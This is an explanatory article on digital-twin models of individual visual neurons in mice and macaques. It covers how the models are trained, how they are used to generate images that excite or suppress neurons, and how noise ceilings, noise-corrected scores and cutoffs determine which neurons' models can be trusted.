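# Testing generated images on digital twins of visual neurons instead of live recordings, and choosing which neurons to trust

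## What a digital twin of a neuron is and why it replaces recordings

A digital twin of a neuron is a model, trained on recordings from that neuron, that predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to any image. Vision neuroscientists build these models for hundreds of neurons at a time, mostly in mice and macaque monkeys. They can then run experiments on the twin that would otherwise need the animal, such as searching photographs for the ones predicted to excite a neuron most, or generating new images meant to excite or suppress it. Some researchers then show the images to the animal and record the neuron's response. Others rely on the prediction alone, and anyone who runs or reads such a study has to decide how far to trust it.

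A digital twin is a mathematical function fitted to pairs of images and neural responses. Despite its name, it has no cell types, synapses or wiring copied from the animal. In 2025, Stanford Medicine compared a twin of the mouse visual cortex to a flight simulator, and the comparison fits the twin's inputs and outputs but not its internal structure. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported that neuroscientists disagree about whether such functions also explain how the brain works, which is a separate question from whether their predictions are right.

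### How a response becomes a number

For most of this work, a neuron's response to an image is the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) it fires in a short window after the image appears. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from a macaque's visual cortex with a thin 32-channel silicon probe while the animal kept its eyes on a small red spot. The screen was gray for 300 milliseconds, then showed 15 images back to back for 120 milliseconds each. The researchers sorted the spikes by neuron and counted those fired between 40 and 160 milliseconds after each image appeared for neurons in area V1, and between 60 and 160 milliseconds for neurons in area V4. The windows start after a delay because the signal needs time to travel from the eye.

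Many mouse studies use a microscope instead of a probe. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) measured a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron is active. They inferred the neuron's activity from this signal and added it up from 50 to 550 milliseconds after each image appeared, which still gives one number per neuron each time an image is shown.

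V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons there that respond to edges at a particular orientation. They distinguished simple cells, whose response depends on exactly where the edge falls, from complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. Many V1 neurons fit neither description, according to *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* (2017), and the classical models often fail to predict their responses to natural images. V4 is a middle stage of the same pathway. Its neurons respond to curves, textures, colors and combinations of these, and nobody has a compact formula for V4 comparable to the oriented edge for V1. In both areas, a neuron responds only to what falls within its receptive field, a limited patch of the visual scene. Receptive fields are larger in V4.

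A neuron usually fires a different number of spikes each time the same image is shown. One that averages five spikes for a photograph might fire three on one showing and eight on the next. Some of this variation is randomness in the firing itself, and some comes from the animal and the experiment. The monkeys' gaze could drift by almost a degree from the red spot without ending a trial, and each image directly followed another, which may have changed the response to it. The mice could run, and their pupils changed size. Walker, Sinz and colleagues could measure gaze, pupil size and running but not control them, so they fed all three into their model. A single spike count is therefore a noisy measure of how a neuron responds to an image. Averaging over many showings gives a better estimate of the image's effect, but every repeat uses time that could have gone to a new image.

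### Core, readout and training

A twin has two parts, a core and a readout. The core is an image-processing network that all the neurons share. It turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, each marking where some pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of texture. Each neuron has its own small readout, which converts those features into a predicted response.

Karantzas and colleagues did not train their macaque cores from nothing. They started from networks that already classified photographs, and used an early layer of one (ConvNeXt) for V1 and a deeper layer of another (ResNet50) for V4, because earlier work had found that successive layers of such networks line up roughly with successive areas of the visual cortex. They went on adjusting the V1 core with the recorded responses and left the V4 core fixed. Each readout then had little left to learn: where the neuron's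 receptive field lies on the feature maps, and how much weight each feature carries there. In symbols, the predicted response of neuron $n$ to image $x$ is

$$\hat r_n(x) = f\big(w_n \cdot \Phi(x)_{p_n} + b_n\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the stack of feature maps, $p_n$ the neuron's position on it, $w_n$ the weights and $b_n$ a constant. In the V4 model the function $f$ keeps the prediction above zero, since a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes.

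Training adjusts these quantities to make a loss as small as possible. The macaque models used the Poisson loss, which for one showing with recorded count $r$ and predicted count $\hat r$ is $\hat r - r \log \hat r$. Over many showings, this loss is smallest when the prediction equals the neuron's mean count, which is why the researchers could show each training image only once. No single count is reliable, but the errors tend to cancel over thousands of different images, and the model learns more from new images than from repeats.

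Testing a twin requires responses close to the neuron's true average, to images not used in training. Karantzas and colleagues therefore kept 75 photographs out of training and showed each one 20 to 50 times during a session, among 7,500 to 15,000 images that appeared once. (For V4, they used the 75 in both gray and color, making 150.) The usual score, called the correlation to average, is the correlation between the twin's predictions for the test images and the recorded responses averaged over repeats. To reduce the effect of chance in training, the group also trained five versions of each model from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

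Dividing the model into a core and a readout also reduces the data needed to model a new animal. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), a core trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex gave accurate models of new mice from limited recordings. These models outperformed those whose cores were trained on only one mouse.

Some models called digital twins predict the activity of groups of neurons rather than single neurons. The V4 twin in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning approaches* (2025), for example, predicts the average activity of patches of cortex 90 micrometers across. Each patch holds many cells, so a claim about one neuron needs a twin fitted to that neuron.

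### The arithmetic behind the substitution

On a good day, a monkey in the study by Karantzas and colleagues completed 1,400 trials, which yielded up to 20,000 stimulus-response pairs per neuron. The same group screened 1,281,167 photographs from ImageNet, a public image collection, on the twin. At 20,000 a day, showing the animal every photograph once would take 64 days, and showing each one 20 times to average out the noise would take about three and a half years. Neither would be possible with the same neuron, because the probe was not a permanent implant and the researchers could record a given neuron only during one session.

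Longer recordings narrow the difference only slightly. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* uses recordings of about 300 V1 neurons in each of two macaques, made over five days. The dataset has 34,000 training images for one animal and 49,000 for the other, plus 1,000 images shown ten times each. Even 49,000 is less than 4 percent of the number of images run through the twin.

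A twin is also differentiable, unlike a recording, so a computer can calculate how the predicted response would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An experimenter can use this information to build an image for a neuron from scratch.

### Images that excite and images that suppress

Researchers use the twin to find four kinds of image for each neuron. Two are synthetic, and two come from an existing collection.

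| Abbreviation | Name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| MEI | most exciting input | an image synthesized to make the predicted response as high as possible |
| LEI | least exciting input | an image synthesized to make the predicted response as low as possible |
| MAI | most activating image | the existing image with the highest predicted response in a large collection |
| LAI | least activating image | the existing image with the lowest predicted response in a large collection |

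To make an MEI, the computer starts from random noise, calculates which small change to the image would raise the predicted response, makes that change and repeats. Karantzas and colleagues ran 256 such steps per image. The same procedure makes an LEI if each change lowers the predicted response instead. The total contrast has to stay fixed, since otherwise the procedure could raise the response just by increasing contrast. Researchers find MAIs and LAIs without generating images. They use the twin to predict the response to every image in the collection, then sort the images by predicted response. They often keep the top and bottom ten or fifteen images and use the same abbreviations for each whole set.

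Synthesis can produce patterns that appear in no photograph, so it can push the predicted response higher, but it can also produce images quite unlike those used to train the twin. A search through photographs stays closer to the training images but can find only what the collection contains. When both methods find similar features for the same neuron, as they did for many of the macaque neurons, the result depends less on either method. In V1, the MEIs and MAIs showed oriented edges and gratings. In V4, they showed curved contours, textured surfaces and color combinations, and for some neurons something that looked like an eye.

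LEIs and LAIs make sense only for neurons with a steady background firing rate, which an image can suppress. A neuron that is almost silent in front of a gray screen has no firing to suppress, so its "least activating" image is an arbitrary choice among the many that evoke no response. For neurons with a steady background rate, Karantzas and colleagues found that the suppressing images were as similar to one another as the exciting images were.

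### The live loop and the loop on the twin

Walker, Sinz and colleagues introduced the name "inception loop" for a cycle that begins and ends with recordings from the animal. On the first day they recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice, using 5,000 natural images for training and another 100, repeated ten times each, for testing. Overnight they trained the network and synthesized MEIs for 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days they located the same cells again by matching three-dimensional scans of the tissue, then showed the mice the MEIs and control images. On the whole, the intended neurons responded more strongly to the MEIs. Williams, in *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*, reported that two other papers, published in *Cell* and *Science* in May of that year, had described computer-generated images that raised the firing of neurons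 in monkeys.

An in-silico loop tests new images on the twin without returning to the animal. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) asked whether plain language can describe what a V1 or V4 neuron responds to. They ran 1.2 million photographs through each neuron's twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses, along with the 15 lowest for neurons with enough background firing. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, condensed captions of those photographs into a short description of the neuron's selectivity. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, drew new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. The researchers call this a "closed-loop framework", a term that elsewhere in the field usually means a loop with an animal in it. They state that they tested the new pictures only on the twin and showed none to a monkey.

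The two designs differ in how they divide the work of proposing images and testing them. In an inception loop, researchers generate images with the twin and test them by recording from real neurons. In the language study, the twin both selected the photographs behind each description and scored the images generated from it. Karantzas and colleagues took a middle course by using a second, separately trained model to score the images the first had found. This removes some errors peculiar to one network, but the score is still a prediction.

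Testing images on the same twin used to select them can hide the twin's errors. The twin's prediction for an image $x$ is the neuron's true average response plus an error, $\hat r(x) = r(x) + e(x)$. A search for the image with the highest $\hat r$ favors images that excite the neuron, but also images for which the prediction is too high. The twin can therefore be badly wrong about the selected image even if its errors on ordinary photographs are small. A new recording would expose the error by measuring $r(x)$, while running the same twin again would only repeat it. The route through language in the study by Lad and colleagues reduces this problem because nobody tuned the new pictures pixel by pixel. Some selection remains, however, because the researchers searched over rotations, sizes and positions of each picture for the version with the most extreme prediction.

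An image that drives the model of a neuron may not drive the neuron itself. When Walker, Sinz and colleagues introduced the method, they noted that deep networks do not necessarily generalize beyond images like those in their training set, so predictions about synthetic images "require experimental verification". One reviewer of Willeke and colleagues' *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* objected that the MEIs might reflect the network's architecture and the statistics of its images instead of the biology. Another praised the same study for showing its synthetic images to the neurons it had modeled, a step "often absent" from comparable work. A good score on ordinary images is not enough to show that a model's synthetic images will work on the neuron. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network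 Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared leading models that had seemed to predict neural responses equally well. They found differences when the models had to produce images that would set a monkey's neuron to a chosen firing rate.

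## Measuring how well a twin predicts a neuron

A neuron's correlation to average depends on both how good its twin is and how consistently the neuron responds to the same image, so a score of 0.4 can come from a mediocre twin of a reliable neuron or a good twin of an inconsistent one.

### From spike counts to a score

Suppose an experimenter shows each of $m$ test images $N$ times. Averaging the spike counts for image $i$ over its repeats gives $\bar r_i$, and running the twin on the same image gives the prediction $\hat r_i$. The correlation to average is the Pearson correlation between these two lists of $m$ numbers:

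$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (\bar r_i - \langle \bar r\rangle)(\hat r_i - \langle \hat r\rangle)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\bar r_i - \langle \bar r\rangle)^2 \; \sum_i (\hat r_i - \langle \hat r\rangle)^2}}$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all the test images.

Suppose the neuron's average responses to four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8 spikes, and the twin predicts 3, 3, 5 and 5. The means are 5 for the neuron and 4 for the twin. Subtracting them leaves −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the neuron and −1, −1, 1 and 1 for the twin. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the products gives 8. The squares add up to 20 for the neuron and 4 for the twin, so the score is $8/\sqrt{20 \times 4}$, or about 0.89.

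The calculation changes slightly if the twin also takes the animal's behavior as input, because its prediction for an image then differs from one repeat to the next. This happens in the Sensorium competition, where teams predict withheld responses of mouse V1 neurons. Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective for the Dynamic Sensorium Competition*, averaged both the predictions and the responses over repeats. Their edition used video, so they compared the two frame by frame. They left out the first 50 frames to give models that rely on earlier frames time to settle.

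### Why a perfect twin scores below 1

A single response to image $i$ on repeat $j$ is the neuron's true average for that image plus noise:

$$r_{ij} = \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Call the variance of $\mu_i$ across images $S$, and the variance of the noise $\sigma^2$. The explainable variance is the image's share of the total:

$$\text{explainable variance} = \frac{S}{S+\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma^2$ is twice $S$, the explainable variance is one third, and the other two thirds of the variance in single spike counts is unrelated to which image was shown.

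Averaging over $N$ repeats leaves $\mu_i$ as it was and divides the noise variance by $N$, provided the noise on one showing is independent of the noise on the next. The averaged responses therefore have variance $S + \sigma^2/N$. A perfect twin predicts $\mu_i$ exactly, and its covariance with the averaged responses is $S$, since the noise is unrelated to the image. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the highest correlation to average that any image-based model can expect:

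$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S}\,\sqrt{S+\sigma^2/N}} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S+\sigma^2/N}}$$

An imperfect twin works the same way. Its predictions are also unrelated to the noise in the test responses, because those responses played no part in training. So its covariance with the recorded averages equals its covariance with the true averages $\mu_i$, and the score splits into two factors:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat r,\mu)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\,S}} \times \sqrt{\frac{S}{S+\sigma^2/N}}$$

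The left factor is the noise-corrected correlation, the score the twin would get if the experimenter could repeat every image forever. The right factor is the ceiling. Correlation to average is the product of the two. (In a small test set, chance matches between noise and predictions also push the score up or down.)

Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) gave the ceiling in this form in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, calling $S$ the "signal power" and $\sigma^2$ the "noise power". They pointed out that a raw correlation of 0.5 might reflect an excellent model of noisy data, a rather poor model of clean data, or something in between.

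The ceiling depends heavily on the neuron and on the number of repeats:

| Explainable variance | Repeats | Ceiling | Noise-corrected correlation needed to score 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 0.33 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 0.33 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

For a neuron with an explainable variance of 0.33, the ceiling is so close to 1 that the raw score nearly equals the corrected one. For a neuron at 0.05 with 10 repeats, a twin must predict much better to reach a raw score of 0.4. More repeats raise the raw score even if the twin stays the same. If a twin's noise-corrected correlation for this second neuron is 0.6, its raw score would be about 0.35 with 10 repeats and 0.51 with 50. The number of repeats therefore affects comparisons between studies, and sometimes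 within one. For example, Karantzas and colleagues repeated each test image only 10 times in mice, but at least 20 times in monkeys.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling, so a twin that scores 0.4 accounts for 16 percent of the variance of the averaged response. For the neuron at 0.05 with 10 repeats, only 34 percent of that variance comes from the images, and the twin accounts for nearly half of this image-driven part. For the neuron at 0.33 with 20 repeats, 91 percent comes from the images, and the twin accounts for less than a fifth of that part.

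### Estimating the explainable variance

Nobody can observe $S$ or $\sigma^2$ directly, but repeated images allow an estimate of both. The noise variance is the variance across repeats of the same image, averaged over all the images, which is the definition in *AVM* (2025), a model of mouse visual cortex. The variance of the averaged responses across images is $S + \sigma^2/N$, so subtracting the noise term leaves $S$:

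$$\hat S = \mathrm{Var}(\bar r_i) - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{N}$$

Leaving out the subtraction would count leftover noise as signal and make every neuron look more reliable than it is.

Recordings differ widely on this measure. *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil and Bair, 2021) compared datasets by their signal-to-noise ratio, $S/\sigma^2$. Dividing this ratio by one plus itself gives the explainable variance. Neurons in the monkey's motion area MT had a median ratio of 3.5, which gives an explainable variance of about 0.78. In mouse data from the Allen Institute, electrode recordings had median ratios of 0.12 and 0.19 for two kinds of stimuli. Calcium imaging, which records neurons through a microscope, had medians of 0.01 and 0.02 under nearly the same protocol. At a ratio of 0.02, the ceiling with 10 repeats is about 0.41, so a twin would have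 to be almost perfect to reach 0.4 on a typical neuron in that dataset.

Calcium imaging sometimes does better. In the 2022 Sensorium data, which also came from calcium imaging, 4,319 of the 7,776 neurons in one track had an explainable variance above 0.15 (Willeke, Fahey and colleagues, 2023, *Retrospective on the SENSORIUM 2022 competition*). A neuron's explainable variance depends partly on the experiment. It rises if the test images include some that drive the neuron strongly, and usually if the experimenter counts spikes over a longer window. Pospisil and Bair found that the gap between the spiking datasets shrank when they estimated the results for a one-second window in each.

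### Measures of accuracy and measures of reliability

Researchers also use several other scores. The first five in this table measure a twin's accuracy, and the last two measure how repeatable the neuron's responses are, without using a twin.

| Measure | What it compares | Best expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation to average | predictions with averaged responses | the ceiling |
| Single-trial correlation | predictions with each single response | the square root of explainable variance, for a twin that receives only images |
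| Noise-corrected correlation | predictions with the estimated true averages | 1 |
| Unbiased explained variance | the same, squared and with a further correction | 1 |
| Fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) | squared prediction error with explainable variance | 1 |
| Split-half correlation | averages from two halves of the repeats | depends on noise and repeats |
| Oracle correlation | each response with the average of the other repeats | depends on noise and repeats |

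Single-trial correlation is low even for good twins. The expected single-trial correlation of an image-only twin is at most 0.57 for a neuron with an explainable variance of 0.33, and at most 0.22 for a neuron with an explainable variance of 0.05. The winning model in the image-only track of Sensorium 2022 had a mean single-trial correlation of 0.325 and a mean correlation to average of 0.600, from the same predictions for the same neurons.

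Single-trial correlation keeps the variation that averaging removes. Some of what the formulas above treat as noise comes from running, pupil size and eye movements, and a twin that receives these as inputs can predict part of it. Turishcheva and colleagues ranked the 2023 entries by single-trial correlation and also reported correlation to average, noting that the latter does not measure how well a model handles behavior. The choice of metric can change which model wins. In the 2022 track that supplied behavioral data, the first-placed model beat the second on single trials, 0.453 to 0.437, but lost on averages, 0.632 to 0.650.

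That advantage can be a drawback for work with generated images, because a twin can predict single responses well for reasons unrelated to the image. *OmniMouse* (2026) describes a model of mouse neurons that can take recorded neural activity as input along with video and behavior. Given one second of past activity, the model forecast the next second about as well as it predicted responses from the video. A high single-trial score from such a model would not show that it can predict which images excite a neuron.

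Noise-corrected correlation removes the ceiling and so allows comparisons between neurons, laboratories and recording methods. The older way to compute it starts by splitting the repeats into two halves, averaging each half, and correlating the two sets of averages. If that split-half correlation is $h$, the ceiling for the full set of repeats is

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{1+h}}$$

For the neuron at 0.05 with 10 repeats, $h$ is about 0.21 and the formula gives 0.59, as before. Each way of splitting the repeats gives a slightly different $h$, and 20 repeats can be split in 92,378 ways. Schoppe and colleagues showed that the splitting is unnecessary. One can estimate $S$ from all the repeats at once and put it into the correlation in place of the variance of the averaged responses:

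$$\rho_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat r,\bar r)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\,\hat S}}$$

This version is still common in sensory neuroscience, for example in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*.

Pospisil and Bair went a step further for the squared correlation. Even predictions unrelated to a neuron will correlate with it slightly by chance, and squaring turns every such accident into a positive number. Their estimator subtracts the expected contribution of noise from the top of the fraction as well as the bottom. After scaling the predictions so that their squared deviations add up to 1, it is

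$$\hat r^2_{\text{ER}} = \frac{C^2 - \hat\sigma^2/N}{Q - (m-1)\,\hat\sigma^2/N}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the products of paired deviations, as in the four-image example, and $Q$ is the sum of the squared deviations of the averaged responses. The formula assumes that the noise is equally large for every image. Spike counts usually vary more when they are higher, so Pospisil and Bair take their square roots first, which roughly evens out the noise.

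They tested the estimator on simulated neurons with 362 images, four repeats and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 (an explainable variance of one third). A perfect model's ordinary squared correlation averaged 0.67, as the ceiling formula predicts, and its corrected estimate averaged 1.00. About half the individual estimates were above 1. The true value can't exceed 1, but for a perfect model some estimates must, so that the errors cancel.

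Choosing among the better corrections matters little. When Pospisil and Bair compared published methods on noisier simulated neurons, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.25, their own estimator, that of Schoppe and colleagues and FEVE performed about equally well. One split-half method, which uses the Spearman-Brown formula $2h/(1+h)$ without the square root, did much worse, giving an average of 1.04 when the true value was 0.5. One would expect an error of that size from dividing the correlation by the square of the ceiling instead of the ceiling, which is an easy mistake to make when writing this analysis from scratch.

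The correction can also change how readers interpret a comparison. Pospisil and Bair found that the winning model in a University of Washington contest to predict V4 responses had a mean corrected value of 0.35 for single neurons and 0.57 for multi-unit recordings, which combine spikes from several nearby cells. With raw scores, a reader could have attributed the whole difference to lower noise in the multi-unit recordings.

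Split-half and oracle correlations show whether a recording contains enough signal to test any twin, and they don't depend on the model. A neuron with a high oracle correlation but a low correlation to average has a poor twin. If both are low, we can't tell from the data whether the twin is good.

### Why the correction fails for unreliable neurons

A noise-corrected score is appealing for deciding which twins to trust because it measures the twin and not the neuron, but it is unstable when the neuron is unreliable. Computing it requires dividing by the square root of $\hat S$, which is the difference between two estimates. For an unreliable neuron, these estimates are close together, so a small error in either one changes the score a lot.

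For the neuron with an explainable variance of 0.05 and 10 repeats, setting the noise variance to 1 gives an $S$ of 0.053. The noise variance left after averaging is 0.1, so the averaged responses have a variance of 0.153. With 100 test images, the standard error of this variance is about 14 percent if the averages are roughly normally distributed. Within two standard errors, $\hat S$ ranges from 0.009 to 0.096. A raw score of 0.4 would then give a corrected score between 0.57 and 1.38, while the correct value is 0.68. For the neuron at 0.33 with 20 repeats, the same raw score would give a corrected score between 0.42 and 0.43.

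By chance, $\hat S$ can even be negative, which leaves the corrected correlation undefined. Schoppe and colleagues warn that corrected values should be interpreted cautiously whenever the signal power or the ceiling is small or uncertain. Willeke and colleagues avoided the problem in the 2022 competition by computing FEVE only for neurons with explainable variance above 15 percent.

Pospisil and Bair show this in real neurons, using MT responses to dots moving in eight directions, with about 10 repeats of each. One neuron with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05 had a corrected squared correlation of 1.81, above the maximum possible value of 1. Another, with a ratio of 0.12, had a corrected value of 0.59, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 1, so the recording gave no information about the model. An analyst would notice that 1.81 is impossible, but would need the confidence interval to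 see that the 0.59 is uninformative.

Correlation to average is less informative about the twin but safer for unreliable neurons. It avoids the unstable division, and these neurons' low ceiling keeps most of their scores low. Selecting neurons by this measure therefore tends to exclude unreliable neurons along with badly modeled ones, which is often what a researcher wants. It also excludes some noisy neurons whose twins are good.

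Correcting a score for noise requires repeated trials, but some papers report a normalized score without them. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses*, which models the auditory system, sets the normalized correlation equal to the raw one for recordings with only one trial, so those scores are uncorrected.

### Scale and offset

In the four-image example, a twin that predicted 30, 30, 50 and 50 spikes would have scored the same 0.89 as the one that predicted 3, 3, 5 and 5. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the correlation, with or without noise correction. So a twin can score very well and still be wrong about how many spikes the neuron fires.

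Willeke and colleagues included FEVE in the competition partly for this reason. It uses the mean squared difference between predictions and single responses, and subtracts the noise variance from both the error and the total:

$$\text{FEVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error} - \sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(r) - \sigma^2}$$

A perfect twin scores 1 on both noise-corrected correlation and FEVE (fraction of explainable variance explained). Suppose a twin ranks every image correctly and has the right mean, but its predictions lie twice as far from that mean as the neuron's true averages do. Its noise-corrected correlation is still 1, but its FEVE is 0. In the image-only track, the second-placed model scored higher than the third on correlation to average (0.598 to 0.587) but lower on FEVE (0.503 to 0.516). Scale errors may explain the reversal, though FEVE also covered fewer neurons.

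Schoppe and colleagues consider errors of scale and offset fairly trivial because a simple linear adjustment removes them, whereas a low correlation means the model does not capture how the neuron responds to the stimulus. They also found that measures sensitive to scale can mislead. An older score, signal power explained, was clearly negative for some neurons in ferret auditory cortex, even though the models captured 20 to 30 percent of the explainable variance.

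Their argument holds for any analysis that only ranks images. Rescaling the predictions changes neither the most activating photograph for a neuron nor the percentage of reference images with a weaker predicted response than a given image. Claims about suppression are less secure, because Karantzas and colleagues expressed predicted activity relative to the firing rate they had recorded in front of a gray screen, and a constant error in the predictions could move a weakly exciting image below that baseline. Researchers can check the twin's scale and offset by fitting a straight line to the recorded averages for the test images as a function of the predictions. If both are right, the line has a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0. Noise in the recorded averages makes the slope less certain but does not bias it.

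## Setting the cutoff and knowing which neurons it leaves

Once every neuron has a score, most researchers set a cutoff and analyze only the neurons whose correlation to average exceeds it. This keeps inaccurate twins from affecting the results, but it also changes which neurons the results describe. In macaque V4, a cutoff of 0.4 removes almost half of the recorded neurons.

### Cutoffs in use

Karantzas and colleagues required an average correlation above 0.4 in both monkeys and mice. Lad and colleagues applied the same cutoff to the macaque twins in their language study. An earlier study of single V4 neurons, which also tested synthetic images on a live monkey, used 0.3. The scores in that study averaged 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If they were roughly normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.4 would have kept about 56 percent of the neurons instead of 71 percent.

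These values are conventions. Lad and colleagues write that experiments in animals would show whether their threshold is enough or they need further criteria. The existing live test in V4 can't show this, because the researchers chose the six best-predicted neurons of each session. Those neurons averaged 0.61, well above either cutoff.

Some researchers set cutoffs on two scores. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, asked whether neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. They used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from about a cubic millimeter of one mouse's visual cortex with an electron-microscope reconstruction of its wiring. The mouse saw 60 seconds of test video ten times. They kept a neuron only if its ceiling, estimated from those repeats, was above 0.4 and its twin's correlation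 to average was above 0.2.

Applying the two requirements separately lets a researcher count how many neurons fail because of a noisy recording and how many because of a bad twin, which a single cutoff doesn't allow. Still, 0.2 is a low cutoff for a reliable neuron. If the ceiling is 0.9, a twin that scores 0.2 accounts for only 5 percent of the image-driven variance. If the ceiling is 0.4, the same score accounts for 25 percent. Ding and colleagues could use this cutoff because they averaged over thousands of connected pairs, so errors in individual twins mostly weakened the pattern they were looking for. A researcher who wants to publish one neuron's preferred image can't rely on such averaging.

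| Neurons | Source | Cutoff | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V4 | earlier study with a live test | 0.3 | 889 of 1,244 | 71% |
| Macaque V4 | Karantzas and colleagues | 0.4 | 205 of 394 | 52% |
| Macaque V1 | Karantzas and colleagues | 0.4 | 443 of 453 | 98% |
| Mouse V1 | Karantzas and colleagues | 0.4 | 561 of 598 | 94% |
| Mouse LM (beside V1) | Karantzas and colleagues | 0.4 | 325 of 350 | 93% |
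| Mouse LI (beside LM) | Karantzas and colleagues | 0.4 | 113 of 126 | 90% |
| Mouse, sending a connection | Ding and colleagues | 0.2, and ceiling above 0.4 | 144 of 148 | 97% |
| Mouse, receiving a connection | Ding and colleagues | 0.2, and ceiling above 0.4 | 3,920 of 4,811 | 81% |

### Why the denominator matters

The last two rows come from the same mouse and the same filter, but 97 percent of the neurons passed in one and 81 percent in the other. Tracing a neuron's outgoing fiber by hand takes a lot of work, so Ding and colleagues chose visually responsive neurons for it, partly by their oracle correlation, which meant these neurons had already passed a test of reliability. The neurons at the receiving end were included because a traced fiber reached them, and more of them failed the filter.

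The high shares of mouse neurons kept by Karantzas and colleagues also come from a preselected group. Before fitting any twin, the researchers excluded neurons that did not fire reliably during the images. They give the share kept across the three mouse areas as 92 percent, which is the average of the three areas' percentages. Because the paper also prints the counts, a reader can work out that the pooled share is 999 of 1,074 neurons, or 93 percent, a trivial difference.

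The discrepancy is larger for macaque V1. The final paper gives 98 percent, or 443 of 453 neurons. The preprint gave 84 percent, which a reviewer of Karantzas and colleagues repeated. Lad and colleagues, who cite the work as Franke et al., also give 84 percent, but for 438 neurons. If 84 percent is correct, the 443 neurons came from about 527 and the 438 from about 521. The data files that Karantzas and colleagues deposited list 458 recorded V1 neurons, which would make the share 97 percent.

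Some 70 neurons may have failed an earlier check and no longer be counted in the final paper, or the 84 percent may have been a mistake. The published numbers don't show which. The V1 recordings also came from a previously published study, so none of these percentages would reflect any selection made there. Depending on the denominator, the cutoff removed 10 neurons or more than 80. A paper can prevent this confusion by stating how many neurons remained after each step, starting with the number that spike sorting isolated.

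### How precisely 75 images measure a score

A twin's correlation to average on 75 photographs is an estimate of its true score, which is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar photographs with the same number of repeats for each. Another 75 photographs would give a somewhat different estimate.

The standard way to find the margin of error is to transform the correlation with Fisher's formula:

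$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The transformed value is approximately normally distributed, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{m-3}$, where $m$ is the number of test images. For 75 images, the standard error is 0.118. A measured score of 0.4 becomes $z = 0.424$, and 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range of 0.193 to 0.655. Converting this range back into correlations gives a 95 percent interval of 0.19 to 0.57. A twin that scores 0.4 might therefore account for anywhere from about 4 percent to a third of the variance in the neuron's averaged responses.

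The same method gives the chance that a neuron passes the cutoff. A true score of 0.3 corresponds to $z = 0.310$, so the measured value must be at least 0.97 standard errors above the true one to pass, which happens for about 17 percent of such neurons.

| True score | Chance of passing 0.4 with 75 images | With 150 independent images | With 300 independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
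| 0.3 | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Errors in the measured scores misclassify more neurons when more of them lie near the cutoff. If 98 percent of V1 neurons score above 0.4, few probably have true scores just below it. In V4, where typical scores are close to 0.4, the errors move many neurons across that cutoff in both directions. To admit only 5 percent of neurons with a true score of 0.3, a researcher needs a cutoff of about 0.46. For neurons with a true score of 0.4, the cutoff must be about 0.55.

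Karantzas and colleagues count the gray and color versions of the V4 test pictures as 150 images, but the two versions of a picture aren't independent. A neuron that responds to the outline of a shape will respond similarly to both, and its twin will tend to make similar errors on them. The interval around 0.4 would stay at 0.19 to 0.57 if the second version added no information, and would narrow to 0.26 to 0.53 if the versions were independent. The real interval lies between these and differs from neuron to neuron, because color matters more to some than to others.

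A bootstrap estimates the error in a neuron's score without assuming how similar the gray and color versions of a picture are. The analyst draws 75 pictures at random from the original 75, allowing repeats, and keeps both versions of each picture together. Recomputing the score for a few thousand draws shows how much it varies. The bootstrap also helps with neurons that respond to only two or three of the test images. Their scores depend almost entirely on those few images, and the error estimate from Fisher's formula, which works best for roughly normal data, can be far off.

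### Selection on noise

Chance errors in the scores would mostly cancel in an average over all neurons, but not in an average over only those that pass the cutoff. This is because a neuron with a true score of 0.3 passes only when chance has raised its measured score above the cutoff.

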